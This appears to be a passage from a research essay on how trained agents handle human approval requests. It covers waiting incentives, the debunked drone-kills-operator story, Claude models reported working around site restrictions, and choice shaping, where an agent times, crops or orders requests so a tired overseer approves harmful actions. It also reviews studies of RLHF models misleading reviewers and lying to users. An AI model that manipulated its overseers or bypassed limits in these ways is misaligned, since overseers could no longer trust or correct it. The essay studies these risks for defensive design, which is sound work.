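Reinforcement learning doesn't always make agents impatient. In *Let it Cook*, Watson, Krishna and colleagues (2026) trained agents to decide where and how long to wait in kitchen tasks and simple video games. An agent could commit to standing still for a fixed number of steps, during which it observed nothing and made no decisions. The agents were trained to do the task as well as possible and, only where this didn't hurt performance, to make as few decisions as possible.

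In one task, the agent puts three onions in a pot, waits 18 steps for the soup to cook, and serves it. The trained agent finished in 33 steps and stood still twice, for 5 steps each time. It fetched the dish while the soup cooked instead of using a longer wait of 15 steps, which would have raised the total to at least 37. In a coffee-making task, the agent fetched sugar while the coffee brewed. Watson and colleagues also added a waiting layer to policies they had already trained for Pong and a pole-balancing task, and the agents then waited well over half the time without losing any reward.

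These agents used waiting time productively, much as the patrol robot might drive to gate 6 while its request is pending. But they were waiting for physical processes rather than human approval. Serving raw soup earns nothing, so they could not profit by acting early. Where waiting did slow the task, as in a game about building up speed to climb a hill, even a little waiting hurt performance.

The agents could also see how many steps remained until the soup or coffee was ready. Watson and colleagues expect their method to work well only when the agent observes everything relevant. A robot waiting for a supervisor's approval has no such countdown, so it can't tell whether she will answer in five seconds or five minutes. If it committed to a 15-step wait and she answered after 3 steps, it would not notice her answer for another 12. An approval system using this method would need to let her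 answer interrupt the wait.

### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story about an agent and its approver comes from a 2023 Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. According to his remarks in Verdict's *claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied*, the drone earned points for each site, but the operator sometimes told it not to attack, so it killed the operator. IoT World Today's *AI Drone May ‘Kill’ Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission* recounts that when its trainers began subtracting points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to stop it.

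No such simulation took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes the society's notice of June 2, which says that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. The story provides no evidence about what a drone would learn. Its reasoning can still be checked, and it depends on several premises that the short version leaves out.

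One premise is that the drone earned points only for destroying missile sites and lost none for ignoring the operator. Designers could easily make this mistake. As in the case above, the reward leaves out the harm, so every refusal only denies the drone points. The learning algorithm would also have to take refusals into account, which some algorithms don't.

The story also depends on what the software does when the operator is silent. Suppose the drone finds ten sites, earns one point for each it destroys, and the operator refuses three, so a drone that obeys earns 7 points. If the software fires unless it receives a "no", a drone that kills the operator at the start earns 10. If the software needs a "yes" before each shot, that drone earns nothing, because a dead operator can't give one. Killing the operator therefore raises the drone's score under veto but not under enforced consent.

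Hamilton's account mixes these regimes. He said the operator "would say yes, kill that threat", which sounds like consent. The society's summary, which Willison (2023) quotes, also gave the human the final "go/no go". But the drone gains from the operator's death only if it can fire without a "yes". Attacking the tower also makes sense only if the drone can fire without approval, since cutting the link would cut off approvals too.

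The designers would also have to include the operator and the tower in the simulation as things the drone could destroy. Many simulations would represent the operator only as a signal. The drone would also have to learn that attacking them raised its score. A system that learns purely by trial and error could "realise" this, as Hamilton put it, only after attacking them in some training runs and scoring higher, but a system that plans ahead with a model of the world could work it out in advance.

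Given all these premises, the conclusion follows. In the off-switch test by Leike and colleagues, one algorithm learned to disable the interruption, which is evidence that the underlying incentive can work. But the drone story has little to do with latency. The drone loses points because the operator refuses, not because he is slow, and it would lose the same points if he refused instantly.

### Reports from deployed agents

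Recent reports from AI companies describe agents that went ahead when they should have stopped. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups its cases into four categories, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee. In most cases, Claude models couldn't finish a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

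These cases resemble preemptive action because the agent could have stopped and asked, but they do not show that slow approval caused them. None of the four categories involves a pending request, and an agent that treats every obstacle as something to get around might do so even if a person could answer at once. Anthropic also thinks clearer limits in the task descriptions might have prevented some of the failures, a fix unrelated to approval speed.

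Better records would help to separate these explanations. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that companies measure how long approvals take, how often requests are rejected, and what an agent does during the delay when it hands control to a person. A company could then check whether unapproved actions become more common as answers get slower. To tell whether the delay itself is the cause, it would still need to vary the delay at random during training, because slow answers also tend to coincide with difficult requests and busy hours.

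### Stopping the reward clock

A designer who wants to remove the incentive can stop counting time while a request is pending, so that γᵈ stays at 1. Asking is then better whenever

h × pH > c

With the earlier numbers, the agent keeps asking for approval as long as the supervisor catches more than 2.5% of harmful proposals, which even Anthropic's testers would do.

Stopping the clock removes the discount but not the other disadvantages of waiting. The intruder may still leave, and an agent scored on tasks finished per hour still scores lower if it waits. It also hides delays that matter to the site's owners, such as a gate staying open for 45 seconds, so the agent has no reason to send its request early or to combine two questions into one.

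The agent might even learn to stall. If it loses a point for each step of patrol but nothing while a request is pending, it can avoid the penalty by asking for approval. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar effect in a small language model that had to gather evidence before answering. The model learned to put off its answer with empty steps, such as turning on the spot. In most tasks, an empty step lowered a turn's score by only 0.2, and the training rule accepted any action that scored within 3.0 of the best one available. The tasks did not involve human approval, but the result supports the concern that agents will delay when the penalty is small.

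Changing the reward for such steps helped only somewhat. In one set of tasks, the share of steps that added evidence rose from 21.2% to 28.0%. For approvals, a small penalty per request would discourage stalling without depending on the supervisor's speed. The penalty has to be smaller than the harm that asking is likely to prevent, or the agent will again stop asking.

### Charging for unapproved actions

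The designer could instead keep counting the time spent waiting for approval and subtract points when the agent acts without it. Suppose the supervisor takes 45 steps and catches 90% of harmful proposals. Asking then earns about 3.4 points, compared with 5 for acting alone, so the average penalty must exceed 1.6 to make asking better. If an audit finds only one unapproved action in ten, the penalty for each one found must exceed 16. With the approver who catches 13.6% of harmful proposals, that penalty must be nearly 29.

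The second half of the drone story shows how such a penalty can fail. The trainers penalized killing the operator, so the drone attacked the tower instead. A penalty for destroying any missile site without approval would have covered both workarounds, and others nobody had thought of. But that penalty would work only if the trainers could tell which strikes had approval, and an agent that is penalized only when caught has a reason to hide what it did.

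A heavy penalty on every unapproved action would make the agent ask about harmless actions too, and the supervisor, facing more prompts, might read each one less carefully. Overman and Bayati avoided this by penalizing both unsafe actions and requests for approval, which is why their agent rarely asked in safe states. Their method requires someone to specify which actions are unsafe, and a site that could do that perfectly would have much less need for a supervisor.

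### Enforcing consent

Software can also make approval a physical or technical precondition. Wang and colleagues found that runtime approval, where the agent asks during its work, was the only category of protection in their survey that pauses the agent until a person decides. If the pause is real, the agent no longer has the option of acting first. It compares asking with dropping the proposal, and asking is better as long as

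γᵈ × [(1 − p)V − p(1 − h)H] > c

With the earlier numbers, the agent keeps asking for approval when the wait is at most 220 steps for the careful approver and 198 for the careless one. Without the lock, those limits were 25 and 4. A lock also works when the reward leaves out harm, because the agent still needs a "yes" to earn anything. That makes it the stronger protection for a company that doesn't know exactly what its reward measures.

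A lock that holds an action until a person approves it has to cover every other action that could have the same effect. If a robot needs approval to run the motor on gate 6 but not to move its wheels, a slow supervisor gives it a reason to block the gateway with its own body. The coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI address this by asking the user to approve a specific extension when they need to go beyond their permitted boundary. This covers more routes than a list of forbidden commands. Microsoft's Agent Framework also supports a policy under which the agent asks a person when its confidence falls below a threshold. That may avoid many prompts, but it leaves the agent to choose whether to ask, and training can change how often it does.

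A lock that blocks actions until approval also leaves the agent with an incentive to act early. An agent that loses points while it waits still gains by getting past the lock, so it makes sense to stop deducting those points as well. But if harmful actions earn reward, the agent would still gain by evading rejections, even without a penalty for delay.

Some tasks can't wait for approval, such as missile defence, where the Pentagon accepts a human veto instead. Where waiting is acceptable, the lock ensures only that someone answers before the robot acts, so harmful proposals can still be approved. If reviewers catch 13.6% of harmful proposals, a robot that never acts without permission would still carry out about 86% of them, each with recorded approval.

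## When an agent learns to shape the choice its overseer faces

An agent that can't act without a "yes" may still influence how easily it gets one. The patrol robot may choose when to send a request, which picture to attach and which alternatives to mention, and each of these can change the supervisor's answer. Training that rewards approval will tend to reinforce whichever way of presenting requests gets approved most often, even for actions people would refuse if they knew more.

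### Choice shaping and good briefing

In *choice shaping*, an agent changes what it asks the overseer, or when or how it asks, so that approval becomes more likely. A good briefing can also make approval more likely. If the robot attaches a clear picture of someone cutting the fence, the supervisor will rightly approve more readily.

We can tell the two apart by checking whether the overseer would still approve with full information and enough time, and whether training rewarded the agent for any difference between that decision and her actual one. Suppose the robot crops a staff badge out of the picture and she approves locking the gate, which she would have refused if she had seen the whole picture. If each approval earns a point, training has rewarded the crop, and the robot has shaped her choice. If a camera fault had cut off the badge, she would have made the same mistake, but the robot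 would not have learned to cause it.

A site could apply this test by giving a second reviewer a sample of requests, all the camera recordings, and no time limit. In this invented example, 10 of every 100 proposals are harmful.

| | Approved | Upheld on full review | Reversed on full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85 | 81 | 4 |
| After learning to brief well | 89 | 88 | 1 |
| After learning to shape choices | 92 | 82 | 10 |

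The approval log shows an improvement in both cases, and the larger one belongs to the robot that now gets every harmful proposal approved.

A rise in reversals could also come from a new supervisor or a busy month. To attribute it to training, the site would need to compare the robot with a second one that had the same training without a reward for approval. The reviewer also needs material that the robot did not select, or the full review will repeat the original mistake. The test can still miss a bad habit for a while, because a robot that crops every picture passes whenever the figure really is an intruder.

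### Timing, options, order and silence

Suppose the supervisor examines three quarters of the requests early in the night but only a quarter near the end, and approves the rest unread. In the earlier comparison of supervisors, that change raised the average reward from −0.2 to +0.6 for harmful proposals and from +0.80 to +0.93 for good ones.

A robot that can hold its requests would then do best to hold the harmful ones until its overseer stops reading. Discounting doesn't prevent this, because it shrinks the later reward without making it negative, while an early harmful request loses points. Holding a good proposal, however, is worthwhile only if the careless period starts within about two and a half minutes, given one-second steps and a discount factor of 0.999. The harmful requests would therefore collect at the end of the shift. The robot wouldn't need to know that they were harmful,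 only which kinds of proposal she rejects when she reads them.

The agent could also make its overseer careless sooner by sending many trivial requests. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start, and a robot that earns a point per approval would also earn points for the trivial requests.

The overseer compares the proposal with whatever other options she can see, so her choice depends on what the robot shows her. Suppose sending a guard to look is worth 6 to her, locking the gate 2 and doing nothing 0. She sends the guard if the robot shows all three options, but approves locking the gate if it leaves out the guard. Bundling a harmful action with useful ones, as described earlier, also works because she has no better choice.

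The order of requests can have a similar effect to timing. If the overseer reads the top of a list carefully and skims the bottom, a robot that controls the order can learn to put doubtful requests last.

What the software does when the overseer doesn't respond determines when the robot benefits from asking. If the software proceeds unless she objects within 30 seconds, the robot gains by asking while she is away from her desk. If it drops unanswered requests, the robot gains by asking when she is present, especially if she is in a hurry. In systems that set the default by an action's risk, an agent that assigns the risk label itself can choose its own default.

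### What the argument needs

The prediction that training will produce choice shaping rests on four premises, each of which can fail.

**Approval raises the reward.** A robot that earns points only for what happens at the gate gets none for the "yes" itself, but if a lock prevents it from acting without approval, it needs the "yes" to earn those points. If the reward counts harm, the robot gains from approval only when the action is good, and any skill at obtaining approval mostly serves the supervisor too.

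**Presentation affects approval.** A supervisor who checks every camera will give the same answer whatever the robot sends. Forming a view before seeing the recommendation may also protect her, as it did the luggage screeners. This premise, which is about people, has the most direct experimental support.

An agent can learn to influence its overseer's choice through presentation only if the presentation varies during training. If the software sends every request immediately and in a fixed layout, the policy never tries an alternative, so it can't learn which presentation works better. A designer can arrange this for a gate request, but it is harder with a language model that writes its own requests, because the wording differs every time.

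When the robot crops a picture in its request, the reward for approval directly reinforces the crop. If the robot sends 40 trivial prompts before a harmful one, the reward is discounted over 40 steps before it reaches the first prompt. With a discount factor of 0.99, 67% of it remains, but with 0.9, only 1.5% does. Elaborate set-ups are therefore harder to learn than misleading wording, and an agent that trains on one step at a time can't learn them through later rewards at all.

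### Agents that learned to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained agents to influence people's choices. Training directly on people would have taken too long, so they first fitted a neural network to records of how people play a simple game. They then trained a reinforcement learning agent against this network and had it play against new volunteers.

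In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, hoping for a reward. The agent had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each square, but it could choose when. It learned to reward the target square when a person was likely to pick it, and the other square when the person was unlikely to pick it. The 157 volunteers chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

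Another game more closely resembles approval. Volunteers had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and not press it when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The agent controlled only when the rare symbols appeared. People made an average of 11.7 errors with the agent's schedule and 9.5 with a random one. The agent put more of the rare symbols late in the session, when people were more likely to press by habit, but still spread them out, because a cluster would have made people more careful. It did this without seeing the person's responses.

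The agent had therefore learned when to present the items that people ought to refuse. The increase was about 23%, in a task that left little room for manipulation. But the trials went by quickly, and the researchers rewarded the agent for causing mistakes. The result supports the premise that presentation affects answers and shows that a learner can exploit this effect, but it doesn't show that an agent rewarded for approvals would learn the same schedule.

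In a third game, people invested money with the agent over ten rounds. An agent rewarded for its own profit began with generous repayments, then cut them sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. An agent rewarded for equal earnings narrowed the gap between the players' earnings. Both agents learned by the same method, so the reward determined whether their influence helped or hurt the other player.

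*Learning to Lie* (2025) extends this work to 25 teams that took advice from an AI assistant. The assistant gave honest help for 10 rounds and then attacked for 15. One version planned its attacks with a psychological model of trust, and the other used a model learned from data. Scores fell significantly below the level projected from the honest rounds with the data-driven attacker (p < 0.01), but the fall with the other attacker was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Tiredness could also have lowered scores in later rounds, but it wouldn't easily explain why the data-driven attacker did significantly more damage.

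The same approach can produce good briefings. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to help people judge whether a text came from a human or an AI. They collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who were right only 51.3% of the time with ordinary explanations. From these decisions, they built a simulator that predicts the probability, q, that a person will answer correctly after reading an explanation. The reward for each explanation was

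max(1 + log q, −5)

An explanation scores about 0.9 if it gives people a 90% chance of being right and about −1.3 if that chance is 10%. The explanations pointed out features to look for and let readers decide for themselves. In a new experiment, people who read the trained model's explanations reached an estimated accuracy of 63.7%, 8 to 12% better than with the other training methods.

If q were instead the probability that a person says "yes", the same procedure would train a model to shape choices. Shu and colleagues' case differs because they knew who had written each text. To train its robot as they did, a site would need to know which proposals were harmful, at least for a sample.

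### Raters with three or ten minutes

Models can learn to deceive people without anyone asking them to. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human feedback makes wrong answers harder to catch. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Reviewers then judged outputs from before and after training, with 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version they were seeing.

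Training increased approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The table gives the catch rate, h, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers did not approve.

| Task and source of the training reward | h before training | h after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of answers and arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
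| Programs, the two simplest tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The reviewers were working at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). The trained question-answering model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed the few tests that reviewers wrote.

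This comes close to the test for choice shaping. People without a time limit supplied the correct answers to the questions, so Wen and colleagues could compare hurried approval with informed judgment. They also trained models on correctness itself, and those models misled reviewers far less often. The imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore seems responsible.

The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of time. Every reviewer of a given task had the same time limit, so the results don't show whether ten minutes with a passage would have restored the catch rate. The models also didn't learn from these hurried reviewers, and one of the rewards came from people who had no time limit. The models learned to satisfy a flawed stand-in for human judgment, and what they learned also worked on the hurried reviewers.

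### Learning from a user's thumbs-up

Approval from users carries an extra risk, because the agent may know whom it is asking. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, an assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant admitted it. The assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to suggest the trip was a bad idea.

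The models started with safety training and explored only through random variation in their answers, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This partly answers the objection that an agent might never try a misleading presentation during training. In a simulated therapy setting, a model learned to give harmful encouragement only to users who would reward it, even when they were just 2% of users. A robot with several supervisors might similarly learn which of them to ask for authorization.

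Filtering the training data helped in some settings. When another model removed conversations it judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about success but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. A filter for misleading approval requests that caught only the obvious ones could likewise lead an agent to learn subtler ones.

Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users, some of them unrealistic by design. Training over as many as 10 steps was unstable and did not significantly increase harm compared with training over one or two. Their evidence therefore concerns misleading messages more than long preparations.

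These models, like those of Wen and colleagues, are far weaker than current ones, and more recent work gives mixed guidance on what has changed. Højmark and colleagues' results with o3, described earlier, suggest that longer training can make a model more responsive to whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' tendency to agree with users grows over several turns of conversation. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of answers. The paper attributes this to training on human feedback, but it tested finished models, so the cause is an inference. When an agent changes its proposal after a supervisor questions it, the change may reflect her doubt and not an error in the original.

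### An agent that learned when to ask

At least one experiment has shown an agent learning when to send requests to real people, though these were not requests for approval. In *Quick Question*, Ho, Balaji and colleagues (2020) sent short questions to 30 phone users for five weeks. For half of them, a reinforcement learning agent decided when to interrupt, using the time of day, the person's location and movement, the state of the phone, and the time since the last question. For the other half, a conventional classifier trained on three weeks of randomly timed questions made that decision.

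The agent earned a positive reward when the person answered a question, and a larger one when the answer was quick. It lost 5 points if the person dismissed the question and 0.1 if the person ignored it. People dismissed 3% of the agent's questions and 6% of the classifier's. When asked, they said they were available 73% of the time with the agent and 54% with the classifier.

The agent also learned to send many questions, because it was penalized so little when people ignored them. People answered only 27%. An approval system that penalized rejection heavily and silence lightly might similarly lead an agent to send many requests.

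The agent asked harmless questions, such as how noisy a place was, and any answer earned the reward. It learned when people would respond, not when they would say "yes" to something they should refuse. Dezfouli and colleagues' agent learned the second kind of timing, but only in a laboratory game. No published experiment appears to show an agent learning to time its approval requests so that people would approve more of them.

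An experiment could give an agent good and harmful proposals at random times and let it choose when to submit each one to its overseer. One copy of the agent would earn reward for approvals and another for correct decisions. If the first copy submitted its harmful proposals later in the overseer's shift than its good ones, and the second didn't, the approval reward would be the likely cause.

### Decoupled approval

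One response is to change how training uses approval. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) propose *decoupled approval* for agents that can influence the feedback they learn from. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. Training then uses the supervisor's score only to make the action she scored more or less likely.

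Suppose the robot can either patrol or play music in the control room. The supervisor thinks patrolling is worth 2 and music 0, but music puts her in such a good mood that she adds 5 to whatever she scores next. If the robot always asks about the action it has just taken, patrolling scores 2 and music scores 5, so it learns to play music.

Suppose the robot draws the two actions separately and picks each option half the time. Music is playing during half of the questions about patrolling and half of the questions about music. The average scores are 4.5 for patrolling and 2.5 for music. The good mood raised both by the same amount, so the robot learns to patrol.

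In general, the observed score is

δ(s, k) + c

where δ(s, k) is her true approval of the queried action k in state s, and c is the distortion caused by the action that the agent carried out. Since the agent draws the two actions independently, c adds the same expected amount to every possible k and leaves the ranking unchanged. The proof requires that the distortion not depend on the question.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where the agent collected apples and could change its feedback by moving the blocks that stored it. All the approval agents trained on one step at a time.

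| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the executed action, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the executed action, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
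| Ordinary learning from secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval and one-step training, and decoupling reduced tampering further. The agent learned to move the blocks in a way that the detector missed.

The approver was a program trained on the true rewards, so the experiment didn't test human judgment. Training took roughly 100 million steps, far more than a person could score. A human would also have to judge actions that the agent might never take, which is harder than judging what happened. Decoupled approval doesn't provide consent either, because the supervisor scores one action while the agent carries out another. A site that also wanted consent would have to ask the supervisor about both actions.

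Late answers need not be a problem, since she can score a stored question whenever she has time. Tiredness is harder to deal with because its effect depends on the question. In the earlier example, it raised the average reward by 0.8 for harmful proposals but by only 0.13 for good ones. A cropped picture also has an uneven effect, since it makes only its own request more attractive. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails when an action increases the approval given to that same action. The method therefore protects against errors that arise when a supervisor becomes more generous about everything, but not against those that arise when she misses more of the harm.

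### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address strategies that need several steps. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Instead of maximizing the whole return, MONA chooses the action with the highest value of

r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how the action turns out. The agent can still learn to do something now that pays off later, but only if the overseer can see why it would help.

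Suppose the robot could send 40 trivial requests to tire the supervisor before a harmful one. She gives each trivial request −0.01 because it wastes her time. Once she is tired, the harmful request would earn +0.6 instead of −0.2. Without discounting, ordinary training adds up the whole sequence, −0.4 + 0.6 = +0.2, and favours it over silence, which earns 0. MONA compares each trivial request with silence, −0.01 against 0, so the robot never learns to start sending them.

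Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate, thorough set.

In another setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to shape its own later decision by hiding the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. For example, it described identical finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. With MONA, nationality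 had no effect on the decisions.

The third setting was a grid where an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. The episode ended when a camera detected this. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and score twice, while the MONA agent did not.

The protection worked only if approval did not depend on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval in the loan task by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task, the agent learned to influence that copy, and the hidden signals returned. A site could bring back the same problem by waiting to see whether a gate closure succeeded before scoring the request.

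MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they judged that monitoring was still adequate for those. The size of a step also matters, because if one step covers a whole shift, the agent can tire the supervisor and exploit her tiredness within that same step.

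MONA does not by itself ensure that an agent will ask for approval. The robot gets the 10 points immediately if it locks the gate without permission, but if it asks first, the points arrive 45 steps later and don't count. The supervisor's estimate has to make up the difference, or one-step training will favour acting without her.

MONA also doesn't stop the robot from exploiting tiredness it didn't cause. Early in the night, a harmful request earns −0.2 and silence earns 0, so the robot stays silent. Near the end of the shift, the same request earns +0.6, so it asks. The harmful requests still arrive when she has stopped reading, even though the robot never planned to wait. Uesato and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their one-step agents without decoupling, which tampered when they came across the blocks but didn't seek them out.

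Before late requests enter training, a rested reviewer could rescore them from the stored pictures. If the reviewer examined three quarters of them, the average reward for a harmful request would return to −0.2 at any hour. The reviewer wouldn't see the outcomes, so this is compatible with MONA, but the site would have to pay for a second review.
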